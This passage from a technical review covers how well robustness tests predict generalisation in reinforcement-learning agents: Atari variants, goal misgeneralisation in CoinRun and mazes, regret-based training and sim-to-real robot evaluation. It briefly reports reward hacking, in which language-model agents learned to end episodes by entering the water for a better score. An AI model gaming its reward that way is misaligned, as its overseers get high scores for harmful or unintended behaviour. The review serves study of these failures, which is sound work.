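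They then asked whether effective robustness to synthetic changes predicts effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The Pearson correlation was 0.24 for the average over many image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial perturbations, so a straight-line fit would explain about 6% of the variation in the first case and practically none in the second. Among individual changes, brightness and Gaussian blur were more closely related to the shifts between datasets, and resistance to adversarial perturbations was more closely related to consistency across video frames, but no single synthetic change predicted all the natural shifts.

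Reinforcement learning studies rarely compute effective robustness. Doing so for Procgen would require many ordinary agents with different training scores, to establish what test score each training score predicts. Neither ARPO nor the dual-agent study could do this with three runs per game.

The choice of corruptions can improve the proxy. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) sorts 40 corruptions into six categories, grouping two together if training on either tended to protect against the same corruptions. Most of the categories are familiar types, such as blurs, lighting changes and spatial changes like rotation. Across 21 models, the average correlation between robustness to two corruptions was 0.67 within a category and only 0.10 between categories. This fits the Atari results, in which resistance to tiny pixel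 changes did not carry over to rotation, although Laugros and colleagues did not include adversarial perturbations in their study.

Tests that covered more categories were also better predictors. Among tests with six corruptions, those with three from each of two categories had an average correlation of 0.69 with robustness on ImageNetV2, and those with one from each of six categories averaged 0.75. These correlations are much higher than Taori's 0.24, but Laugros and colleagues measured robustness as a plain drop in accuracy. They state that their models had comparable accuracy on ordinary images, yet the models range from small to very large networks, so some of the correlation may still come from general competence.

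### Training on the test's own perturbations

Scores on brighter and blurrier images were among the better predictors of generalisation in Taori's data, but models trained on such images showed no substantial effective robustness when the dataset changed. A score can predict generalisation without causing it, and training directly for the score can stop it from predicting generalisation.

A simple model shows how. Suppose an agent's score on a brightness test is A + T, where A is its general ability to ignore superficial features and T is what it has gained from practising on altered brightness. Suppose its held-out score depends only on A. If no agent has practised, T is zero and the two scores correlate perfectly. If agents practise by different amounts, unrelated to A, the correlation falls to

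σ_A / √(σ_A² + σ_T²),

where σ_A and σ_T are the standard deviations of A and T across agents. When the two are equal, the correlation is 0.71. When practice varies three times as much as ability, it is 0.32. The test has not changed, and every agent that practised has a better score than before.

This situation arises easily in reinforcement learning. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) points out that many methods of training for generalisation have a matching test, which applies the same modification to the trained policy. SA-DDQN and RADIAL train against norm-bounded perturbations, and their developers judged them mainly by their scores under norm-bounded attacks. High scores show that the training worked as intended, but they are much weaker evidence of robustness to other changes than the same scores would be from an agent that had not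 been trained against such attacks.

Keeping some perturbations out of training restores part of the test's value, but only if they differ enough from the ones used in training. An agent trained on changes in brightness may do well under altered contrast because the two are so similar. By the logic of Laugros and colleagues' categories, a tester should hold out a whole category, so that an agent trained on lighting changes is tested on rotations and shifts, for example.

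## Atari games made easier

When an agent scores lower on a blurred screen or with a heavier torso, it may have learned something that works only in its training environment, or the change may have made the task harder for any player. Most perturbation tests can't separate the two. Let V be the highest return that any policy could earn in the original environment and V′ the highest in the changed one. If an agent's return falls from J to J′, its loss is

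J − J′ = (V − V′) + [(V′ − J′) − (V − J)].

The first term is the change in the best possible return, and the second is the growth in the agent's shortfall from it. Suppose an agent's return falls from 90 to 60 while the best possible return falls from 100 to 80. The harder task accounts for 20 of the 30 points lost, and the growth in the agent's shortfall accounts for the other 10. Researchers rarely know V or V′, but they can choose a change that makes the task easier. V′ is then at least as high as V, so the growth in the agent's shortfall must account for the whole loss.

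Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to Atari in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They made variants of the games that they expected people to find no harder, checked this with human players, and then tested agents trained only on the original games.

### Editing a game's memory

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so researchers cannot rewrite the rules directly. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the games by overwriting values in the console's memory while they run. In Freeway, for example, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. The right cell is sometimes harder to find. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, 21 and 50, but the game recalculates cell 50 at every step, so only a change to cell 21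 moves the paddle. By 2025 the HackAtari software offered more than 224 variants of 33 games.

### Pong and Freeway

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles until one has 21 points. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. The built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, which keeps the paddle close to the ball's height. An agent can therefore read the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

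One variant breaks this link by freezing the paddle for part of each rally:

1. At every step, HackAtari compares the ball's current position with its previous one.
2. If the ball is travelling towards the agent, HackAtari puts the opponent's paddle back at the height where it last hit the ball.
3. When the agent returns the ball, the opponent can move again.

The opponent now has less time to get into position, which should make it easier to beat. But an agent that relies on the paddle gets an outdated height just when it needs to return the ball.

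In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic and earns a point for each crossing. A collision knocks the chicken back. Blüml and colleagues tested agents in one version with all the cars stopped and in another called "stop all cars edge". These are the scores for six algorithms, four of which (DQN, C51, i-DQN and M-DQN) belong to the DQN family. IMPALA here is the training algorithm that the network in the CoinRun experiments was named after.

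| Player | Pong, original | Pong, frozen paddle | Freeway, original | Freeway, stopped cars | Freeway, "edge" version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 32 | 0 | 34 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | 34 | 0 | 40 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 31 | 8 | 39 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 33 | 35 | 11 |
| People | −15 | −12 | 18 | 36 | not tested |

Five of the six algorithms went from winning at Pong to losing heavily when the paddle was frozen. Their original scores were a misleading guide to this, since the two algorithms with the lowest scores in ordinary Pong, IMPALA and C51, had the highest with the frozen paddle. Importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that influence an agent's choice, would not have exposed the problem either, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that tracked the ball properly.

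The Freeway scores are harder to explain than those in Pong, where the edit targets one suspected cue. PPO, C51 and M-DQN did better than usual in one version with stopped cars and failed almost completely in the other, while IMPALA did the reverse. Some agents may have learned to wait for the car in front to pass, and so never moved when it was parked in their way, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

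### Results across 17 games

The full comparison covered 17 games and 32 variants, with one to four per game. Most agents trained for 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of continuous play. They trained and played with sticky actions, so they failed in Pong and Freeway despite practice with random repeats. Blüml and colleagues ran 30 episodes in each version and normalised the scores so that 0 is a random player's level and 1 is expert level, set by professional game testers. For individual games, they subtracted a random player's score in each version and then calculated the relative change, so −100% means the agent does no better than chance in the variant.

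Applying that measure to their published scores, for the 15 games that people also played, gives these results:

| Algorithm | Games | Median change | Games with a drop of more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 15 | −95% | 14 |
| M-DQN | 15 | −92% | 12 |
| i-DQN | 15 | −96% | 13 |
| C51 | 10 | −100% | 8 |
| PPO | 15 | −98% | 13 |
| IMPALA | 15 | −83% | 10 |

IMPALA's average over all the variants still exceeded expert level, but its results varied widely. The average is an interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the results. IMPALA beat the expert score in only five of the 15 variants that people played. Its score rose from 3,543 to 240,218 in Asterix, but it scored zero in Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest. The expert scores come from the original games, so they don't show how well an expert would do on the variants.

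The human comparison used 128 people recruited online. The researchers excluded another 32 who stopped playing, left phases unfinished or had technical problems. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played a variant for 15 minutes. Average scores rose on the variants in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variant replaced two banks with police cars, and by about a third in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze.

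The human players were not experts. PPO outscored them in 12 of the 15 original games, but in only two when the agents played the easier variants. IMPALA outscored them in 12 of the original games and in five on the variants. Outscoring people in the original game therefore did not reliably predict that an agent would still do so when the game became easier.

### How good the human evidence is

People always played the original first, so part of their improvement may come from practice. No group played the original twice, so the size of this effect is unknown. Practice alone is unlikely to have doubled the score in Freeway, but it could explain the three-point gain in Pong. Only about eight people played Pong, and the confidence intervals for its two versions overlap. How the game works is better evidence than the human scores that frozen-paddle Pong is easier.

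People also had advantages over the agents. They could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variant, while the agents' networks stayed fixed, so the human test was not zero-shot in the same sense. Freeway players could also read on the instruction page that all the cars had stopped. These differences matter if the aim is to compare human and machine intelligence, as the paper's title suggests. They matter less if the human test is only a check on difficulty, since a person who knows about a change can still show that the changed game is playable.

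Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variants partly because most agents' scores dropped on them, so the medians in the table do not estimate how often agents would fail on easier variants in general. The wider set includes several variants on which agents improved. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stopped moving, for example, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031. Selecting variants this way is still sensible for finding failures, and one well-understood failure is enough to show that an agent relied on a shortcut.

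### Easier for people and easier for a learner

Whether human ease is the right standard depends on what makes a game easy. A person who sees a ladder and a baby kangaroo at the top of the screen can guess the aim, but an agent that learns by trial and error must first find a reward by chance. In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO directly on the variants, which is a useful check. Their agents trained for only 10 million frames, and at least three people played each game.

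| Variant | PPO, original game | PPO, moved to the variant | PPO, trained on the variant | People, original | People, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, frozen paddle | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Frostbite, static ice | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

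PPO learned the Pong variant at least as well as the original game, so the variant is not too hard for this kind of learner. The collapse must therefore come from what the agent learned in the original game. The same holds for Ms. Pac-Man. The human evidence for that game is unclear, because scores rose in the 2024 study and fell in the 2025 one.

In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, PPO scored zero even after training on the easier versions, so a zero from a transferred agent does not show that it overfitted. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the baby. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safe but also removes a nearby source of points. An agent that relied on punching monkeys can no longer score, and V′ may even be lower than V. Its zero shows that it never learned to finish the level. This is a real fault, related to pursuing the wrong goal,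 but the simplification was designed to detect a different one.

Training a fresh agent on the variant is therefore a better control than human play for how difficult the variant is for machines. This requires a full training run per variant, and an agent that fails may not have trained for long enough. Human play can still show that someone who understands the game would manage the change.

### Unfamiliar images

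Another objection, that an edited game produces images the network has never seen, applies to only some of the variants. Turning PPO's boxer red cut its score from 99 to −1, and this edit is more like the brightness tests than a test of reasoning. But unfamiliarity alone does not explain which edits lower the score. In Breakout, PPO scored 391 in the original game, 413 when all the blocks were red, and 4 when the paddle and ball were red. The frozen paddle in Pong adds no new colours or shapes, and changes only which positions of the paddle and ball occur together.

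Object-centric agents provide a more direct test, because they receive information about the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. Some see masks that hide the background, and others receive a list of each object's type and position. Blüml and colleagues found that changes of colour had little effect on these agents. With the red boxer, an agent that used simple masks still scored 96. Unfamiliar pixels can't explain why most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in performance. Agents with masks scored zero in Kangaroo and in Freeway with stopped cars.

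SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees based on relations between objects, had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. They lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. An agent that is given the objects must still learn which ones to use, since the opponent's paddle in Pong is also an object. But two kinds of agent with masks scored 12 against the frozen paddle, while ordinary PPO scored −15, so training on Pong does not inevitably make an agent rely on the opponent's paddle.

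### Reading a failure and a pass

If an agent fails on a variant of a game that is easier for learners as well as for people, greater difficulty cannot explain the failure, so the agent's original score depended on something that good play does not require. The failure identifies the cause only if the edit isolates a single cue, and it does not show how many other cues the agent uses.

Passing is weaker evidence than failing, as in other perturbation tests. IMPALA coped with the frozen paddle and with stopped cars but scored zero in four other easier games. PPO scored 39 in the "edge" version of Freeway and 8 in the other version, so a tester who had used only the "edge" version would have approved it. Success on an easier task also does not show that an agent could handle a harder one. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may overfit to HackAtari's variants as the benchmark becomes more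 popular, which would make a pass even less informative.

### Newer agents and rewritten games

Two follow-ups from October 2026 share authors with the earlier studies, so they are not fully independent checks. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) reimplemented Atari games instead of editing their memory, which allows changes that were not possible before, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. They trained PPO on 15 of these games and tested it on modified versions without retraining. Scores fell on most modifications, including simplifications and visual changes that did not affect gameplay.

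They describe the change in score as a proxy for generalisation, but concede that some modifications are not meaningful tests because they alter the objective or the best policy. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, dynamics and rewards separately, and keeping simplifications apart from harder variants. The Kangaroo results show why this separation is needed.

*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) changes how object-centric agents represent positions. The agent receives each object's position relative to a chosen anchor, p − q, instead of its position on the screen, p. The anchor position q is usually that of the player's character. If the whole scene shifts by t, the agent's input stays the same, because (p + t) − (q + t) = p − q. The researchers trained agents on 13 games for 40 million frames, with five runs each, and tested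 them on shifted screens and HackAtari variants, using ten of the games for each test.

| Agent | Loss on shifted screens | Loss on HackAtari variants |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, screen positions | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 1% | 4% |
| Simpler network, screen positions | 44% | 62% |
| Simpler network, relative positions | 5% | 7% |
| PPO from pixels | 88% | 7% |

The near-perfect scores on shifted screens follow from subtracting the anchor's position and are not evidence of wider adaptability. The results on HackAtari variants are more informative because many of them change more than the scene's position. Relative positions helped both networks a great deal, but the agents received exact object positions from the game's memory and the researchers chose the anchor by hand.

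Ordinary PPO lost only 7% on these variants, whereas in the 2025 study it lost more than half its score in 13 of 15 games. The two studies used different variants, measures and lengths of training, so the figures don't show that PPO has improved. Derstroff and colleagues measure how much of its score above the lowest possible score an agent keeps. By that measure, the 2025 agent would have kept only 15% in frozen-paddle Pong, so the choice of variants probably explains much of the difference. The pixel-based PPO that lost 7% on these variants lost 88% when the picture merely moved, so its small loss on one set of changes did not predict its loss on another.

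## Agents that stay competent but pursue the wrong goal

The agents that lost to a frozen paddle in Pong could no longer play the game, but other agents keep their skills in a new environment and use them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Under the paper's definition, it occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it acts capably but as though it were maximising a different reward. "Goal" here describes a pattern in the agent's behaviour and does not imply that the agent has wishes or plans. The training reward can be entirely correct, so checking it for errors will not reveal the problem.

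### The moved coin

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, where the coin is normally at the far right of every level. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated this result. In the recordings on the page *coinrun videos*, the agent still dodges monsters and obstacles on its way to the end, but it receives no reward and runs out of time.

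In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 levels with moved coins. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. Most of these successes seem to be accidental, because a crude program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right collected the coin in 55.50%. With so many levels, the difference of 3.6 points is too large to be sampling error, but it could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a better comparison by measuring how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin did have some effect on their behaviour.

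Moving the coin shows that the agent has the wrong goal but not which one. It could be heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall. A tester who relied on the critic would therefore have wrongly inferred that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

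When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents went to the end without it far less often. In the replication, agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of each level learned to collect it wherever it was. A maze task needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese in the upper right corner, then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around that corner. The mouse kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

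### Why the robustness score does not reveal the goal

Let R_coin(π, c) be the expected return of policy π in level c when the coin gives the reward, and R_end(π, c) its return if reaching the end gave the same reward instead. In every training level the coin is at the end, so

R_coin(π, c) = R_end(π, c) for every policy π.

Now suppose a perturbation u turns level c into u(c), perhaps by adding sticky actions, strengthening gravity or rearranging the platforms. As long as the coin stays at the end,

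R_coin(π, u(c)) = R_end(π, u(c)).

A policy that always reaches the end therefore gets a perfect robustness score for collecting the coin, even under stronger perturbations or on held-out levels from the original generator.

To see which tests would help, compare an agent that seeks the coin with one that seeks the end of the level. The reward is the coin, and the feature that accompanies it in training is the end of the level. The table shows which agent would head for a given place:

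| | Reward present (coin) | Reward absent (no coin) |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature present** (end of the level) | Both agents | Only the end-seeker |
| **Feature absent** (elsewhere in the level) | Only the coin-seeker | Neither agent |

Only the top-right and bottom-left cells are informative, and training levels contain neither. Moving the coin creates both in a single level. Deleting the coin creates only the top-right cell, and every policy then scores zero, so the tester has to watch where the agent goes. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on all four combinations, using 950 images from different stages of the levels with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

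Some perturbations could even favour the wrong agent. If a change in colour makes the coin hard to recognise, a coin-seeker may fail while an end-seeker carries on as before. The tester would then conclude that the end-seeker is more robust.

Premise 4 of the inference from robustness to generalisation fails here. A high return in the perturbed levels shows that the agent can reach the end, but the agent may need to find the coin to get a high return in new levels. Premise 2 also fails, because none of the perturbations separates the coin from the end of the level.

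### The lava gridworld

In an earlier experiment, an agent lost its competence instead. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small grid environments for testing safety. In one, the agent has to cross a bridge over a lake of lava to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point for each step. The researchers trained the agent on a single map, then tested it on maps where the bridge was one cell higher or lower.

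They trained two algorithms, Rainbow (an extension of DQN) and A2C, for a million steps with 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. On the changed maps, Rainbow scored −72.5 on average and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. The failure was obvious from the score, without the tester having to guess what the agents had learned. Almost any change to the route would probably have exposed it.

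Language models also did badly at first. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested them on the same task and found strongly negative scores before any training on it. With reinforcement learning, the training and validation scores rose together, including for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Training can therefore repair this kind of lost competence. Leike and colleagues argue that robustness problems tend to correct themselves because a more robust agent earns more reward. That argument does not apply to CoinRun when the coin is always at the end of the level, because an agent that switched from seeking the end to seeking the coin would earn no extra reward.

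A low score alone does not show whether an agent has lost its skills or pursued the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares how probable the agent's path is under two explanations. The first is that the agent was heading efficiently for some goal, with the probability averaged over a list of possible goals. The second is that it was following a fixed rule that reacts only to what is directly in front of it, with the probability averaged over possible rules. If the agent scored badly but its path is more probable under the first explanation, they classify this as goal misgeneralisation.

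On scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start. But the test requires a list of possible goals, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### Training on the levels with the highest regret

Mixing in levels with moved coins works if there are enough of them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies how many an agent needs and whether a different training objective could reduce that number. It calls a level distinguishing if a policy that is optimal for the substitute goal can be suboptimal for the true one. A level with the coin at the end is non-distinguishing, because every policy that is optimal for reaching the end is also optimal for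 getting the coin.

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose that 1% of these levels are distinguishing and that a perfect policy earns 1 in every level. A policy that always pursues the substitute goal then averages at least 0.99, and training may stop at this policy because it rarely finds the exact optimum. The same policy could earn almost nothing in deployment if nearly all the levels there are distinguishing.

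The alternative objective uses regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible return (V − J in the Atari comparisons). In a level θ it is

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of R(π′, θ) − R(π, θ).

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the levels:

min over π of max over Λ of E[G(π, θ)], with θ drawn from Λ.

Λ can be any distribution over the available levels, so if a policy ignores the true goal, the adversary can put all the weight on distinguishing levels, where the policy's regret is high.

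Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best minimax regret is also within ε of the best possible return in deployment. They assume that the agent sees the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level and the best minimax regret is zero. A policy within ε of that therefore has an average regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment.

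Regret also avoids a problem that arises in robust reinforcement learning, which maximises the lowest return. In a maze where walls block every route to the cheese, all policies earn zero, so an adversary that minimises return gains nothing by looking further. Regret in that maze is also zero, so an adversary that maximises regret has to look for levels where the agent could have done better.

The experiments used three mazes with a simulated mouse. In the first, the reward is cheese, usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, but distinguishing levels separate the cheese from the dish. In the third, the mouse earns rewards by opening chests with keys. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has learned to collect keys wastes time on keys it does not need. The share of distinguishing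 levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

The researchers compared three training methods:

- Domain randomisation draws levels from the fixed mixture.
- Prioritised level replay draws from the same mixture but stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on those.
- ACCEL also makes random edits to the stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits never changed whether a level was distinguishing.

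Domain randomisation needed about 10% of training levels to be distinguishing to generalise correctly in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. ACCEL with an exact calculation of the highest possible return did best, generalising correctly in all three tasks at every share above zero, even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

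Regret can rarely be calculated exactly outside small mazes. The practical alternative is to estimate it from the highest return that any earlier attempt achieved in the level. In the key task, there were few chests and attempts rarely opened many of them by chance, so this estimate was unreliable, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule, because the share needed depends on both the task and the training method.

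Even the agents that improved still failed when the goal was in certain places. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested trained mice on 122 versions of one maze, with the same walls and starting position but the cheese in a different place each time. Their maps colour each cell by the mouse's average return when the cheese was there. More advanced methods and larger shares of distinguishing levels produced mice that found the cheese in more positions, but many mice still missed it in some. A mouse that finds the cheese in 110 of the 122 positions appears 90% reliable on average, but it may fail every time in the other 12. The maps cover only one maze and one training run for each setting, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

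### Catastrophes hidden by the average

An average return also may not show how an agent fails. In CoinRun, an agent that falls into lava scores zero, just like one that stands still until time runs out. Suppose two agents each solve 95 of 100 new levels, but in the remaining five, the first runs out of time and the second falls into lava. Their average returns are identical, although only the second agent would be dangerous if the lava represented a real hazard.

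*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) counted catastrophes and solved levels separately. Some agents performed perfectly in the limited number of environments they trained on but failed dangerously in new ones from the same distribution. In a gridworld where agents had to find a goal while avoiding lava, the researchers tried averaging the action values of nine networks and adding a classifier that blocked actions it judged likely to be catastrophic. According to a summary by the Oxford research group OATML, these changes reduced catastrophes without lowering the share of levels solved. A tester who looked only at solved levels could have missed the improvement.

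Averaging five agents worked less well in CoinRun, where it did not significantly reduce catastrophes. A jump can end in lava about five steps later, and the agent cannot change direction in the air. OATML suspects that averaging made successive actions less consistent, which is harmless in a gridworld but harmful when the character has momentum.

An agent can even get a higher return by causing a catastrophe. In another of the 2017 gridworlds, the agent is on an island and must reach a goal without entering the water. It loses a point for each step, and entering the water ends the episode, so doing that quickly can score better than wandering until time runs out. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* found that smaller models learned to head for the water and that their training scores rose slightly before levelling off. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model reached the goal and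 scored about 45, but other runs did not do so reliably.

Recording catastrophes separately solves the problem of identical scores, but rare catastrophes still take many tests to find. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent levels without a catastrophe.

### Can a tester list the features to separate?

People proposed some of these tests before anyone had seen the failures. Langosco and colleagues took their maze and key tasks from earlier suggestions by Evan Hubinger and Matthew Barnett, who had reasoned about what an agent might learn instead of the intended goal.

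When a program generates the environment, a tester can find in its code which variables always accompany the reward, such as the coin's distance from the end wall, and change each in turn. Often the tester doesn't need to know which one the agent relies on, because putting the coin in a random place separates it from the wall, the right-hand side and the end of the usual route at once. The 2025 methods automate part of this search without needing to know the substitute goal in advance, but they need a generator that can produce levels that distinguish that goal from the intended one. When the training mixture contained no such levels, ACCEL could prevent the failure only if its edits could create them.

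A list of the generator's variables may still omit features that the network uses. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The generator's code might describe the target simply as a "line", so a tester reading it might not think to vary colour and shape separately. The agent could also rely on the line's size, orientation or contrast with the background.

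The training reward in this example does not determine whether the gem or the red line is the correct goal, so someone has to decide what the designer intended. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

Armstrong and colleagues try to help testers by having an algorithm propose the alternative goals. Their agent explored 50 CoinRun levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and produced two hypotheses about what its earlier reward had been for, which corresponded to reaching the end and getting the coin. A person could then choose between two example images, which is easier than thinking of the distinction unaided. After this choice and further training on moved-coin levels, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of new ones, compared with 59.13% for the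 ordinary agent.

The algorithm is proprietary, and the result comes from a single game. More importantly, the agent had already explored levels where the coin was away from the end. The method therefore helps when testers have environments where the two goals differ, but a tester with only the training levels must still think of moving the coin.

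## Predicting the performance of real robots

In a game like CoinRun, the disturbed levels and the new ones usually come from the same generator. Robotics offers a more independent check, because researchers can disturb a policy in simulation, run it on a physical robot as the unseen environment, and see whether the simulated score is a good proxy for the real one.

### New colours and a real robot finger

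Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, ran this check on many policies trained by reinforcement learning. (OOD means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) Their robot is a finger with three joints that either reaches for a cube in a bowl-shaped arena or pushes it to a target. An encoder, a network trained beforehand on simulated images, compresses each camera image into ten numbers. The policy receives these numbers instead of the image, along with the angles and speeds of the joints.

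The researchers trained 240 encoders and then 11,520 policies that used them. The encoders had seen cubes in eight colours but the policies in only four, which allowed a graded series of tests:

1. The four colours from the policy's training.
2. Colours that the encoder had seen but the policy had not.
3. Colours new to both.
4. A sphere in place of the cube.
5. The real robot.

The proxy is a generalisation score for each encoder, measured without moving the finger. A small network was trained to predict the joint angles and the cube's position from the encoder's ten numbers, using images with only some of the colours. The score is the network's accuracy on images with other colours. Training a policy to reach the cube takes about 1,000 times as much computing as training this network.

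Reward in the training environment correlated with reward on colours that were new only to the policy, but not with reward on colours that were also new to the encoder. The generalisation score correlated significantly with reward in both cases, and more strongly when the encoder had not seen the colours. Most of the correlation came from how well the small network located the cube, which makes sense because a finger cannot reach the cube if the estimated position is wrong.

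The correlation weakened when Träuble and colleagues adjusted for accuracy on familiar images. This adjustment separates generalisation from general competence, as effective robustness does in image classification. After the adjustment, the correlation vanished among policies trained with a penalty on large weights, for colours that the encoder had seen. An apparent benefit of "disentangled" encoders, in which each number in the output tracks one feature of the scene, also vanished.

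The researchers ran 960 of the reaching policies on the physical finger with no further training. Policies that did well with new colours in simulation tended to do better on the real robot. The encoders' generalisation scores also predicted real performance, especially when the researchers calculated them from labelled photographs of the real robot.

This is good evidence for the proxy. It plausibly worked because new colours and real photographs both give the encoder images unlike its training data, and so expose the same weakness, as Premise 2 requires. But the researchers tested each policy with the cube in only two positions, and the 960 policies shared 96 encoders, so they were not independent. The version of the proxy that worked best also needs labelled images from the real environment, which a tester often lacks.

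In a harder test, the researchers chose 50 policies with high generalisation scores and tested them on green and blue cubes. About 80% of these policies brought the real finger within 5 cm of the cube. The researchers did not run this test on policies with low scores, so it does not show how much the selection helped. The evidence for pushing on the real robot is a record of successes by selected policies, not a correlation.

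### Measuring mistakes in a ranking

Developers often use a simulator to choose between policies, so they care most about whether it ranks them correctly. Rank correlation penalises every swap of adjacent policies equally, even though swapping two policies that perform almost equally well does little harm. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) instead weights each mistake by the difference between the two policies' real-world performance.

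Let R_i be the real success rate of policy i. If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, their violation is |R_i − R_j|. If it puts them in the right order, the violation is zero. For N policies,

MMRV = (1/N) Σ over i of [max over j of violation(i, j)].

Here are three invented policies and three invented simulators, with success rates in per cent. The average error is the mean difference between simulated and real success rates.

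| | Policy X | Policy Y | Policy Z | Rank correlation | MMRV | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 80 | 74 | 44 | | | |
| Simulator 1 | 70 | 75 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 5 points |
| Simulator 2 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 13 points |
| Simulator 3 | 40 | 37 | 22 | 1.0 | 0 | 33 points |

Simulator 1 reverses X and Y, which are 6 points apart in reality. The largest violation is therefore 6 points for X, 6 for Y and 0 for Z, and the simulator's MMRV is the average of these, 4 points or 0.04. Simulator 2 reverses Y and Z, which are 30 points apart, so its MMRV is (0 + 30 + 30)/3 = 20 points, or 0.20. The two simulators have the same rank correlation. Simulator 3 ranks the policies correctly but halves every success rate, so it would be a poor guide to whether any of them is good enough to use.

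### The same perturbations in simulation and reality

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares robustness in simulation with robustness to the same kinds of perturbation in reality. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The researchers tested five VLAs (π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7) on nine tabletop tasks, which included picking and placing objects, rotating them, and opening and closing things.

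The researchers used three simulators, VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM, and four kinds of perturbation. Vision perturbations change the lighting, blur or contrast; layout perturbations move the objects; language perturbations reword the instruction; and behaviour perturbations give the robot an unfamiliar object to handle. The researchers ran 20 simulated trials and 5 real ones for each combination of policy, task and perturbation. The whole study used 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials.

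The table shows the rank correlation between simulated and real success across the five policies, with MMRV in brackets.

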